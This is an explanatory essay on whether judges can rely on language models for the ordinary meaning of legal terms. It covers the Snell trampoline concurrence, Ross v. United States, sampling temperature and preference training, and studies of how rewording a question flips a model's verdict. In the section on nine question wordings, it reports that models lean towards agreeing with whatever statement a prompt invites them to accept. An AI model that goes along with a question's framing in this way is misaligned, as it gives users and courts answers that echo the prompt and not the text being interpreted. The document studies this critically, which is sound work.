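# How language models settle on default readings of legal language

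## Ordinary meaning, and why judges have asked language models about it

The ordinary meaning of a legal text is what its words would convey to ordinary speakers rather than specialists. American courts look for it when a case depends on a word that a contract, statute or insurance policy doesn't define. Since 2024, a few judges have asked language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, what such words mean, and legal scholars have argued over whether they should. A model asked such a question without arguments for any side will usually favour one reading. That reading is its default, and a court that consults the model needs to know where the default came from and how much weight it deserves.

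Under the long-standing doctrine of ordinary meaning, words carry their everyday sense unless something clearly shows that the drafters meant a technical one. This statement of the doctrine comes from *Reading Law* (2012), a treatise by Justice Antonin Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner. Their reason is that people have to understand and apply the rules they live under in daily life, mostly without expert help. Newsom (2024), a federal appeals judge, uses their statement in his opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, which opened the judicial debate about language models.

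*The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026) explains that Colorado courts read an insurance policy as a person of ordinary intelligence would, and resolve ambiguous terms in favour of the policyholder. Whether a court finds a term plain or ambiguous can therefore decide who pays.

Textualists are judges who keep to the words of the text. In contract cases, almost everyone agrees that the aim is to work out what the parties meant when they signed, and textualists treat ordinary meaning as the best evidence of it. *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2024) presents the case for textualism as resting largely on cost and certainty. The rival approach, contextualism, admits testimony and other evidence from outside the document, which makes trials longer and lets each side recall the bargain in a way that suits it. Critics answer that textualism leaves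 judges as free as contextualism does, because the tools for finding ordinary meaning are so loose.

### The older tools

Judges can most easily interpret words by relying on their own sense of the language, but doing so risks overconfidence. Arthur Corbin, who wrote a standard treatise on contracts, warned that a judge may jump to an "instant and confident opinion" that the words allow only one reasonable meaning. Experiments by Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), which Arbel and Hoffman cite, support his warning by showing that laypeople and judges both overestimate how many others share their reading of a contract.

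Although someone else wrote the dictionaries, a judge still has to choose among them and among the senses in each, and their entries don't reflect the document in which the disputed word appears. Litigation after Hurricane Katrina shows that consulting many sources can still leave the meaning in dispute. Property owners in New Orleans had policies that excluded damage by "flood", and they argued that the word did not cover water released by the negligence of the Army Corps of Engineers. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises, along with case law and two Latin maxims of interpretation. In 2007 it held that "flood" unambiguously meant any inundation, whatever the cause. Critics called the dictionary analysis misleading and accused the court of siding with insurers.

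Corpus linguistics looks for ordinary meaning in a searchable collection of real texts instead of a dictionary. Stephen Mouritsen, who advocates it for contracts, gives the example of an insured person who dies while snorkelling and whose policy excludes injury in "any sports or athletic contest". A search of newspapers and books for the words that appear near "sports" shows that people use the word mainly for competitions with rules, which snorkelling is not. But the method compares short snippets and leaves out the rest of the contract.

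Researchers can survey ordinary speakers directly about what a word covers. *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, by Engel and McAdams, uses as its benchmark Kevin Tobia's survey of more than 2,800 people on whether "vehicle" includes such things as a bus, a bicycle or a skateboard. A court can see from the spread of answers how divided speakers are. But a survey is expensive for a single lawsuit, and in an insurance dispute, people who hold the same kind of policy have a motive to answer in favour of coverage.

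### Language models and the proposal to use them

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers train it in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the words that actually came next a little more likely. A model at this stage may continue a question with more questions. Post-training then makes it follow instructions and give the kind of answer that people or automatic graders prefer.

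A user then supplies a prompt, which is the full text given to the model, including the question. Unless the service also runs a web search, the model produces its answer from its weights and the prompt, without looking any words up.

Arbel and Hoffman coined the term "generative interpretation" for the use of such models on legal texts. They propose that in contract cases a court give the model the contract, along with outside evidence where useful, and have it predict what the parties would have said at signing about the meaning of the disputed words. They concede that they cannot prove such predictions correct, because in most contract cases nobody knows what the parties intended. But they say the predictions are good enough for many cases and far cheaper than the Fifth Circuit's work.

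Arbel and Hoffman's first demonstration returns to the word "flood". They used ten models to convert the exclusion clause and a set of other phrases into embeddings, instead of questioning a chatbot. Embeddings are long lists of numbers that place related phrases close together. The cosine distance between two such lists u and v is 1 − (u · v)/(|u||v|), which is zero when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Phrases about floods were close to the clause largely regardless of what had caused the water, while control phrases such as "tears of joy" were further away. They read this as support for the Fifth Circuit.

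The distance is fairly thin support because it measures relatedness, and words can be related in many ways. "Fire" was closer to the flood clause than "tears of joy" was, and they suggest this may be because fire is another hazard that people commonly insure against. They pooled ten models because they had found results from this method fragile. They also acknowledge that the judge must still choose how close is close enough to make a meaning plain.

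### The trampoline case

Newsom, a judge on the Eleventh Circuit, had read a draft of the proposal when he wrote his opinion in *Snell*, which the court decided on 28 May 2024. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. Someone was later injured on it, and Snell sought coverage under a United Specialty policy that included "landscaping" but did not define the word. The district court reviewed the parties' dictionary definitions, concluded that installing the trampoline was not landscaping, and ruled for the insurer.

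On appeal, Newsom spent many hours on the same definitions but could not find a test in them. If landscaping had to be natural, walkways and accent lights would not count. If it had to serve appearance, neither would regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once done and considered landscaping. Still, nothing in photographs of the trampoline looked like landscaping to him. He could not say why, and he distrusted a decision made on instinct.

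On what he calls a lark, Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The answer described changing the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included paths, fences and water features as well as planting. Because this definition matched his own sense of the word, Newsom was wary of embracing it. He then turned to the question at the centre of the lawsuit: "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT answered yes, it "can be considered a part of landscaping", because a trampoline would alter the look and function of the space. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, gave a similar definition but a more equivocal answer about the trampoline.

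The trampoline answer hardly counts as separate evidence, because it repeats the definition from the earlier answer almost word for word and then applies it. "Can be considered" is also a weak standard. Somebody could consider many things landscaping, but the dispute was over what an ordinary reader of the policy would take the word to cover. Newsom himself acknowledges that asking the ultimate question might have been a mistake.

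The court affirmed on a different ground and left the meaning of "landscaping" open. Alabama law makes an insurance application part of the policy, and Snell had denied in his application that his work included "any recreational or playground equipment construction or erection". Newsom joined the court's opinion in full and put his experiment in a separate concurrence, which has no force as precedent. He concluded with "a pretty firm 'maybe'" on whether models could be useful, as one tool among several.

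His main argument was that models learn from the everyday writing of a great many people. He added that they can use context to distinguish a bat in the attic from a baseball bat, and that anyone can consult them at little cost. He also acknowledged that models tend to make things up, that their training data underrepresents people who write little online, and that lawyers might try different models and prompts until they got the answer they wanted. Later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*, he consulted models again, this time about the phrase "physically restrained".

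LawProse's *Judge Kevin Newsom's Arresting Candor in a Momentous Opinion* soon predicted that history would record the concurrence as the first significant use of AI in judicial decision-making, but granted that nearly all of it was dictum, or remarks the outcome did not depend on. A defender of corpus linguistics objected on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that Newsom had offered no data for his claim that models map how ordinary people use words. The objection is fair for *Snell*, where the evidence is a handful of answers.

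### Ross, and the argument since

In February 2025, ChatGPT came up in a criminal appeal that raised a related question, about common knowledge rather than the meaning of a word. In *Ross v. United States* (Shanker, Howard and Deahl, 2025), three judges of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals each wrote an opinion about a woman who had left her dog in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes on a 98-degree day (37°C), with the windows open a few inches. A trial judge had convicted her of animal cruelty. The animal control officer who examined the dog thought it looked fine, and no witness had given the temperature inside the car. The appeal judges had to decide whether common knowledge could fill that gap in the proof.

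Judge Deahl, dissenting, would have upheld the conviction. To test his sense of what was common knowledge, he asked ChatGPT whether it was harmful to leave a dog in a car in such heat for that long, and the answer was an unqualified yes. His three law clerks asked the same question and got answers that differed in wording but all began with "Yes". He then tried the facts of an older case, in which the court had reversed a conviction over a German shepherd left outside for five hours at 25°F (−4°C), and the answer was that it depended. Deahl denied that ChatGPT is a good proxy for common knowledge, since it can also answer questions most people can't, such as what the forty-first element is. He argued only that a belief is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true.

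Judge Shanker, writing for the majority, shared the doubt about ChatGPT and tested it on a different precedent. The court had once held that, without evidence such as mileage or purchase price, a jury could not find beyond a reasonable doubt that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth $1,000. ChatGPT valued such a car at $3,000 to $5,000. Deahl responded by asking again, adding "beyond a reasonable doubt" to the question. ChatGPT then answered, much as the court had, that the car was likely worth that much but that it depended on condition and mileage. Each judge had found support by choosing what to ask. Deahl's first question about the dog also left out the shade and the officer's testimony, on which the majority had relied in reversing the conviction.

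Judge Howard joined the majority and wrote separately about AI in courts. He approved of both colleagues' experiments because neither had delegated the decision. He worried about confidentiality, since a judge who pastes briefs or a draft ruling into a service that trains on its users' text could expose the court's deliberations before the decision is public.

The discussion in 2026 still centers on Newsom. The *Colorado Lawyer* article, written for practitioners, discusses his two concurrences and ends with a newer piece by Newsom and his chief clerk, Alana Frederick, which distinguishes the ordinary *meaning* of words from the ordinary *understanding* of them. In one of their examples, a railway requires tickets for animals, and a teacher boards with a basket of live snails. A snail is an animal, but few passengers would think the rule covered snails. Newsom and Frederick think that models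 may help with ordinary understanding, which depends on context and unspoken assumptions.

Opponents doubt that models are fit for either job. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, argue that private interests shape the models and make them unreliable arbiters of language. The most developed critique comes from Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), who find two gaps in *Generative Misinterpretation*. The first is reliability. If small changes to the prompt or the settings flip the answer, asking a model is like running a survey with one respondent and questions made up on the spot. The second gap, which they call epistemic, is that even a perfectly repeatable method may measure the wrong thing.

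Critics had also objected that no experiment could show a model's reading to be right, because legal meaning has no answer key. Hoffman admits in *Contract MadLibs* that this objection stumped him and Arbel at first. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) responded in *Generative Gap Filling* by making an answer key. They took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, described a dispute the term would have settled, and offered four possible versions of the term. About 465 lay readers picked the right version roughly half the time, while a panel of leading models did so 88% of the time.

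This is much better evidence than the flood diagram, although the task was easier than a court's. The models only had to recognise the right term, and the rest of the document may have contained clues to what the parties wrote. When Arbel and Hoffman withheld the whole contract and told the models to guess, they still scored 68%, against 25% for chance. Much of their success therefore came from relying on what such deals usually contain. This led to errors when the parties had agreed on something unusual. All six models missed the same five contracts, each of which reversed the customary term.

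An expectation that strong, present before the model has seen the document, raises two questions for any court considering consulting one. The first is how the model's training and the wording of the prompt lead it to a reading. The second is whether a model that settles on a reading before anyone has argued for another is doing the same thing as a judge who makes up her mind before the hearing.

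## How a trained model comes to prefer one reading

To begin answering a legal question, a language model turns the prompt into numbers and runs them through a long series of calculations, which its weights determine. This produces a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Grimmelmann and colleagues looked at an older OpenAI model's probabilities for the word following "have a nice". "Day" had a probability of 47.7%, "weekend" 9.8%, "evening" 2.7% and "thusly" 0.000023%.

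A separate rule, the sampling strategy, picks one word from the list. The program adds that word to the text, runs the longer text through the model to get a new list, and repeats until the answer is complete. Only the text changes during this process, not the model's weights. The text includes more than the user's question. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) explains that a chatbot puts the developer's hidden instructions before the question and also includes earlier exchanges from the same chat. When the paper was written, ChatGPT also carried information between chats by default, so a judge's previous conversations could affect the answer she got.

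### The probability of a reading

A model can express the same reading in many ways. "Yes", "Yes, it can be" and "A trampoline would count" all treat Snell's trampoline as landscaping, so the probability of that reading is the total for all the answers that adopt it. For a single answer y, made up of the words y₁ to yₙ, the probability given a prompt x is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

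Researchers can't list every possible answer and add up the probabilities, so they usually ask for a yes or a no and look only at the first word. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) did this in *Prompting from the bench* with 15 models and 138 insurance scenarios. They counted differently capitalised forms of "yes" together and did the same for "no".

The shortcut is less safe when the question leaves the form of the answer open. Arbel and Hoffman give the example of a prenuptial agreement under which millions of dollars depended on when the wife filed for divorce. She had filed twice. After the opening word "The", an OpenAI model gave "second" a probability of about 95%, which seems to favour the later filing. But Arbel and Hoffman warned against taking the figure literally, because an answer that began "The first filing" might go on to say that this filing would not control.

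### How temperature turns a majority into unanimity

The sampling strategy has a setting called temperature, which controls how closely the choice of words follows the top of the list. If a word has probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the program picks it with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a single word decides between two readings, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. At temperature 1, the program picks them at those rates. At temperature 0.5, the exponent is 2, so squaring the probabilities gives 0.49 and 0.09, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.84 and 0.16. At temperature 0, the formula is undefined, so the program takes the most likely word every time, making the probabilities 1 and 0.

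Even a temperature slightly above zero has nearly the same effect. Waldon and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 in their tests, and at that setting the less likely reading in this example would appear about once in 4,800 answers. A court could ask the question a hundred times, get the same reading every time, and never learn that the model had assigned the other reading a probability of 0.3.

In this simple case, temperature changes how often the default reading appears but not which reading is the default. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that with longer answers, temperature can change which complete answer is most likely, because it acts on each word separately.

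### What the probabilities do not measure

A probability of 0.7 for a reading means that this model, given this prompt, has a 70% chance of producing an answer that uses that reading. It does not mean that the model is 70% confident in the reading or that 70% of English speakers share it.

The confidence a model states in a reading is different from the probability that it will give that answer. Arbel and Hoffman asked a chatbot how likely one reading of an insurance policy was, and it answered "90%". When Grimmelmann and colleagues put the question to GPT-4, the model gave the text "90%" a probability of about 54%. A court can't tell from either figure how likely the reading is to be right.

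Grimmelmann and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to fill in the blank in "Rating = __ / 100" without giving it anything to rate. About 45% of the time, it chose 50, 0, 10, 90 or 60. A preference like this, stored in the model's weights before it sees any case, is a trained prior. Models have trained priors on legal questions too. For example, Arbel and Hoffman's models guessed contract terms fairly well without seeing the contract.

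Engel and McAdams presented their results on the word "vehicle" as probabilities. But as The Volokh Conspiracy notes, they conceded that they had measured the chance of GPT giving a positive response and had not directly measured how people would understand the word. Running the query more often doesn't solve this. Thomas Lee, who used corpus linguistics as a justice of the Utah Supreme Court, and Jesse Egbert compare repeated runs to asking one person the same question again and again. The variation between runs would not match the differences between people that Tobia's survey recorded.

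### What post-training adds

Waldon and colleagues asked two OpenAI models for a haiku about Georgetown's football team. The older model, which had only been pretrained, produced something like a contest announcement, offering the winners a free pass to the next game. GPT-4o, which had also been post-trained, wrote the haiku.

Developers train the model on requests paired with suitable replies, and then on ratings of replies. Some of these examples are about language itself, and their quality varies. In a public dataset from Nvidia, a model offered "Ring, Wing, King, and Stung" as rhymes for "flung", and raters gave the reply three out of four for helpfulness and two for correctness. Waldon and colleagues present only a few such cases, from two public datasets, and the big companies keep their data private, so it's hard to know how much bad advice about words the training data contains.

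Preference training may matter more for default readings, because it can make a model favour an answer far more strongly than its raters do. In the usual procedure, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict those choices. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores, subject to a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. If a share p of the raters prefer one answer to another, Slocum and colleagues prove that the ideal result of this training is

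new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the exponent 10 to 100. If the two answers start out equally likely and raters split 80–20, a model trained with β at 0.1 gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. If the readings instead start at 0.7 and 0.3, as before, even a 55–45 preference for the more likely reading raises its probability to about 95% at the same β.

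This formula is similar to the one for temperature, since both raise a quantity to a power. But a user can often reset the temperature, while preference training changes the model's weights. Slocum and colleagues found that raising the temperature works reasonably well for one-word answers but quickly spoils longer ones. Their preference-trained model kept naming the doctor in its stories Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied more, but one story broke down into fragments of computer code.

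The proof describes an ideal end point, which real training may not reach. It also concerns the preferences of raters, who judge whole answers and may care more about clarity than about the scope of "landscaping". Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that exaggerating a majority is sometimes useful, because some disagreement among raters is error. But when a contract term is ambiguous, the minority may not have misread it.

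*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a "typicality bias" in raters, who systematically favour familiar text when they compare answers. If this is right, preference training will tend to amplify whatever is already typical.

### How much the answers narrow

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the narrowing in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy from each stage of training. For each question in 15 sets of tasks, they drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and compared the answers' meanings using embeddings. On average, the finished chat model kept 34% of the variety of the model it started from. A version trained to reason before answering kept 38%, and turning off the reasoning did not restore the variety. They conclude that the loss is in the weights.

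In story writing, the reasoning model's vocabulary became much more varied while its stories grew more alike. A judge who repeats a question could likewise get the same reading in new words each time and mistake the answers for independent support.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which are not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following precise instructions and 38% on a programming test. A disputed legal term usually has no answer key for separating correct readings from wrong ones.

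Researchers disagree about which stage of training narrows a model's answers. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study by Liu found that training on example replies preserved variety and that preference training reduced it. After preference training, the model's answers all meant the same thing for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Yet Karouzos and colleagues found that their reasoning model lost 62% of its variety while learning from example replies, before preference training began. Those examples came from only two other models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its experiments, training on examples raised or lowered variety depending on the model and the data, so the training method alone is a poor predictor of how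 narrow a model will be.

It's also uncertain how far findings about writing apply to verdicts. A judge who asks a model whether a trampoline is landscaping wants a decision, and post-training may narrow a model's choices between options less than it narrows the model's writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* by having two families of small open models write stories and, separately, choose the better of two stories. After post-training, the stories the models wrote became more predictable, by 7% to 9% in one family and about 24% in the other. When the models chose between stories, however, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point, although the data could not rule out a rise of about five points on the most contrasting pairs. Training did make their choices more sensitive to a story's length and to the order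 in which the stories appeared.

Choosing between stories differs from interpreting a policy. Jonathan Choi made a more direct comparison by putting questions of ordinary meaning to models with and without post-training. Waldon and colleagues report that he found the effect of post-training varied with the question and the model family. Post-training can therefore strengthen a default reading, but a court can't assume that it has done so for the word at issue.

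### The argument from the scale of training

Newsom called the training data the best reason to think models might help with interpretation. As he understood it, the data runs "from the highest-minded to the lowest", from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, so a model can predict how ordinary people use words. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer who has had Claude draft judicial opinions, went further and wrote that using AI to find the ordinary meaning of English words should be about as controversial as using GPS to find directions.

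Lee and Egbert reply that a large collection can still be a poor sample. OpenAI has described its sources only in general terms, and nobody can tell which of them affected a given answer. Lee and Egbert argue on The Volokh Conspiracy that even a perfect sample would not be enough, because the dispute in *Snell* was over whether people use "landscaping" for functional improvements that involve no plants. To settle that, someone has to examine the uses and count them, which a chatbot's answer does not show.

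Waldon and colleagues also argue that a model asked about a word may imitate metalanguage in its training text without drawing on the far larger body of text in which people simply use the word. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) define metalanguage in *Speaking of Language* as language about language. Training text contains a great deal of it, including dictionary entries, textbooks and forum posts about grammar. A model that imitates this material can repeat its mistakes. For example, Waldon and colleagues quote a forum user who declares that "any" should always be followed by a singular noun, although "any blueberries" is correct.

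They support the point with a 2023 experiment by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy. Language models generally gave a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". But when Hu and Levy asked models directly whether a sentence was good English, the answers could contradict those probabilities. Waldon and colleagues suggest that a model might similarly give "landscaping work such as installing recreational equipment" a low probability and still answer yes when asked whether the term fits. That example is hypothetical, and Hu and Levy tested grammar on models that are now old. Still, the experiment shows that a model's answers about usage can contradict what it has learned about usage.

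Grimmelmann and colleagues make the simpler objection that exposure to text does not by itself make something an authority on English. A tortoise that heard all of ChatGPT's training text through a loudspeaker would be no more of an authority than before. Exposure might explain why a model is good at judging meaning, but someone first has to show that the model is good at it.

Proponents have responded partly by making more modest claims. In *Deleon*, Newsom gave models a "valuable auxiliary role" alongside dictionaries and other tools. Arbel and Hoffman argue that a model need not be perfectly accurate, so long as it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. A defender could also say that post-training merely teaches a model to express what it has already learned about usage, or that developers could build a better model from carefully checked judgments about language. Waldon and colleagues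 consider both replies and answer that even perfect training data would not guarantee that a model can accurately describe the patterns it has learned.

Proponents could fairly point out that the distinction between using words and talking about them also causes trouble for surveys. Tobia's respondents were talking about the word "vehicle" when they said whether it covered a skateboard. If their answers are good evidence, a model that faithfully summarised what ordinary people say about words would be useful too. Purushothama and colleagues accept this much and treat it as a reason to compare models' answers with people's. The argument's weak point is that the comments about words in the training text come from people such as dictionary editors and grammar forum regulars, who aren't a sample of ordinary speakers.

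### Three kinds of spread

People who call a model's answers unstable may mean any of three things, and each has a different cause.

A model's answers can vary across runs, even when the prompt and settings stay the same, because sampling is partly random. Lee and Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times. It answered yes 68 times, said 18 times that the work could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and attached conditions the other 14 times. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, makes such answers repeatable. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random choice.

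Spread across wordings is variation in a model's answers between prompts that ask the same thing. Purushothama and colleagues wrote nine versions of each of their questions, one of which only changed "yes or no" to "no or yes". Each version is a new prompt, so it produces new probabilities. Lowering the temperature doesn't remove this variation and may increase it. Suppose one wording gives coverage a probability of 0.55 and another gives it 0.45. At temperature 1, the two wordings would produce similar sets of answers, but at temperature 0 the model would find coverage every time under the first and never under the second. Real models do vary with wording, though the leading commercial ones vary less than smaller ones, according to Schneider and Anastasopoulos.

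Spread across models is variation between systems with different weights. It may be smaller than the number of competing products suggests, since *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports similar answers to open-ended questions from 25 models, although Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of its evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*

A model's answers can vary widely when a question is reworded and almost not at all when the same wording is repeated. In the example of 0.55 and 0.45, rewording the question flips the default, but each wording has one default, which every copy of the model shares because every copy has the same weights. If two judges in different states send the same prompt to the same version, with the same hidden instructions and settings, their answers come from the same set of probabilities, so the second answer is not an independent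 opinion. If both judges switch to the other wording, both get the opposite default.

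## How the wording of the question changes the answer

When Judge Deahl added "beyond a reasonable doubt" to his question about the old Dodge, ChatGPT's answer became more guarded. That was reasonable because the added phrase changed the meaning of the question. A model is prompt-sensitive when its answer changes even though the reworded question means the same thing, and the important measure for a court is how often such rewording turns a yes into a no.

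A prompt's formatting can change a model's answers even when the words stay the same. Arbel and Hoffman cite a 2024 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which changing only meaningless formatting details shifted accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

### One question in nine wordings

Purushothama and colleagues ran the most extensive experiment on legal language, which they presented at a computer science conference in Montreal in June 2026. Each of their 138 scenarios pairs a definition from an insurance policy with a loss. In one, the policy covers damage to a car and its accessories, and the owner claims for a navigation unit that broke in a minor accident. The researchers tell the model to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory", then ask whether the owner is covered.

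The researchers asked each question in nine ways. The table shows them in shortened form for John, a contractor modelled on Snell, who installed a trampoline.

| Gist of the question | How often the verdict went against the majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered, yes or no? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
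| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Is John covered? A: covered. B: not covered. | 39% |
| Is John covered? A: not covered. B: covered. | 24% |

For each model and scenario, the majority verdict is whichever of "covered" or "not covered" the model gave under most of the nine wordings. The right-hand column gives the share of cases in which each wording produced the other verdict. The temperature was 0, so the differences came from the wording, not random sampling.

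Testing 15 models on 138 scenarios gave 2,070 model-scenario pairs. The model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of those pairs. If each verdict were a fair coin toss, all nine would match about once in 256 pairs, or in about eight of the 2,070.

Unanimity is a strict standard, though, because one confusing wording is enough to break it. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that people also struggle with "disagree" followed by "not". When they dropped the four wordings that most often went against the majority, the other five agreed in 699 pairs, or about a third. In the remaining two thirds, the verdict still depended on which of these fairly simple questions was asked.

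Some of the largest shifts came from prompts that asked the model to agree with a statement. When the researchers changed the statement from "John is covered" to "John is not covered", the rate of "covered" verdicts from Llama-70B, an open Meta model with 70 billion weights, shifted by 44 percentage points. The rate shifted by 46 points in the post-trained version, which nearly always agreed that the policyholder was not covered, whatever the scenario. This fits earlier research, which found that models can lean towards agreeing with a statement when a prompt openly invites them to.

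A missed negation can also reverse a verdict. When asked whether it disagreed that John was not covered, GPT-4 tended to give the opposite verdict from human readers. This suggests that it was following the scenario but answering a different question from the one asked. A judge can avoid this error by wording the question plainly, which makes it easier to guard against than a leaning she doesn't know about.

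The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was the most consistent of the 15 models. It gave five of the nine unanimous results, and in 125 of its 138 scenarios, at most two wordings produced the minority verdict. Across the five simpler wordings, it gave the same verdict in 92 scenarios. In the other 46, a third of the total, a user could have obtained either verdict by choosing among those five wordings.

### Stopped clocks

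Some models had the opposite problem and gave the same answer whatever the facts. Asked the plainest version of the question, three models returned one verdict for all 138 scenarios. Two small Llama models, with a billion weights each, always found coverage, and a post-trained Llama with eight billion weights never did. Three more models gave the same verdict in at least 127 scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to a stopped clock, which is right only by coincidence.

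If a model would answer "covered" in every scenario, its answer is a default response rather than a reading of the policy, which would depend on the wording and on what happened to the policyholder. The scenarios involved terms as different as "accessory", "wear and tear" and "flow of water", and most people surveyed found coverage in 84 of them and no coverage in 54. Such a model's answer about the navigation unit is not evidence of what "accessory" means.

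A judge who asks a model a single question can't tell whether it read the question carefully or would give the same answer to any question. Even a test with many questions might not expose the problem if it reports only a score, because a model that always answers "covered" matches the majority of people in 61% of these scenarios. A better check is to add some cases that are clearly covered and some that are clearly not, and see whether the model's answer changes.

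The nine wordings also help to show what these models consistently favor. A model that says "yes" to every yes-or-no question and always picks the same letter from a list will split its verdicts five to four in every scenario, because "yes" means "covered" under some wordings and "not covered" under others. The post-trained version of the smallest Llama split five to four in 129 of the 138 scenarios. A preference for a particular word may therefore explain both its perfect consistency across scenarios and its inconsistency across wordings.

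Post-training created some of these defaults. The 8-billion-parameter Llama answered that the claim was covered in 80 scenarios before post-training and in none afterwards, while the count for Google's Gemma rose from 39 to 131. Meta and Google probably did not intend to teach their models a view of insurance claims, and a court would have no reason to suspect that the models had one.

A constant answer can also hide some sensitivity to the facts. The post-trained Llama-70B kept agreeing that policyholders were not covered, even though its probabilities rose and fell somewhat with the share of people who found coverage. These shifts were too small to overcome the default.

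### Two thousand paraphrases

Nine handwritten wordings are a small sample, and several are questions no judge would ask. Jonathan Choi tested many more in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. He took the five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's 2024 article and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, rewording both the scenario and the question. He compared the probabilities that models gave to the two competing answers. Choi concluded that the models' judgments are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing", to the choice of model, and to the method used to turn its output into a verdict.

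Choi was criticising a proposal by Arbel and Hoffman, who reply that he reported how widely the probabilities spread but not how often the verdict changed. They calculated this from his figures for GPT-4.1. The verdict flipped in at most 1.8% of the paraphrases in one dispute, at most 3.0% in another, and 2% to 9% in a third. In the other two, it flipped in 28% to 52% and 31% to 47%, which they admit approaches a coin flip. They add that all five disputes come from the most contested questions that reach appeal courts.

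Although these figures come from Choi's opponents, they are still bad news for a court facing either of the last two disputes. They also show that almost any rewording will change a model's answer when it is close to an even split, while a strong preference for one reading can survive a good deal of rewording. Some of the changed answers may be legitimate, since Purushothama and colleagues point out that Choi's machine-written paraphrases sometimes altered the wording substantially, and a few may have changed the question's meaning.

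Arbel and Hoffman argue that the unevenness has an advantage: a model's uncertainty can be measured, so lawyers and judges can learn when to distrust it. A court could run many paraphrases and disregard the answer if the verdict kept changing. This precaution is sensible, but it requires a sound way to count the flips. Choi used two measures, one based on the probabilities of the first word and the other on the model's confidence. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that the verdict in his third scenario flipped at least 28% of the time on the first measure and at most 3.5% on the second.

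Arbel and Hoffman blame the instability in Choi's results on the use of first-word probabilities to measure a model's answer. They cite research in which the most probable first word disagreed with the written answer more than 60% of the time. Purushothama and colleagues also relied on first words, but they checked 1,242 of Llama-70B's responses by hand and found that the method matched the written answer in 1,217. But they checked the version without post-training, while the research Arbel and Hoffman cite concerns post-trained models, so it remains unclear how much of the instability would appear in the answers a judge reads.

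Arbel and Hoffman also ask what the models are being compared to. In another part of Choi's study, which asked questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich, the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points away from the average human answer, and GPT-4.1's was 19.7 points away. This comparison doesn't address prompt sensitivity, because two people can disagree while each gives the same answer however the question is phrased.

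### When the answer is always A

A model's answer can depend heavily on the form of the sentence, as it did with the prenuptial agreement in *Famiglio v. Famiglio*, the case with two divorce filings. Grimmelmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a later model than the one Arbel and Hoffman had used, about the dispute and examined the different ways it could word its answer. If the answer began "The" and went straight to the choice of filing, "first" was twice as likely as "second". If it began "The date of the", "second" was five times as likely as "first", even though both sentences answered the same question about the same agreement.

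Limiting the model to a multiple-choice answer, similar to what Arbel and Hoffman had suggested, would remove the variation in phrasing. But when Grimmelmann and colleagues tried this on a question worth millions of dollars, the order of the options determined the answer. GPT-3.5 gave option A a probability of 91% whether A was the first filing or the second. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet gave A 96% when it was the first filing and 94% when it was the second.

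Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, instead favoured the second filing in both orders, giving it a probability of 90% as option B and almost 100% as option A. One early version of GPT-3.5 also favoured the second filing both times, though less strongly. The other six versions that Grimmelmann and colleagues tested preferred option A in both orders, some only slightly.

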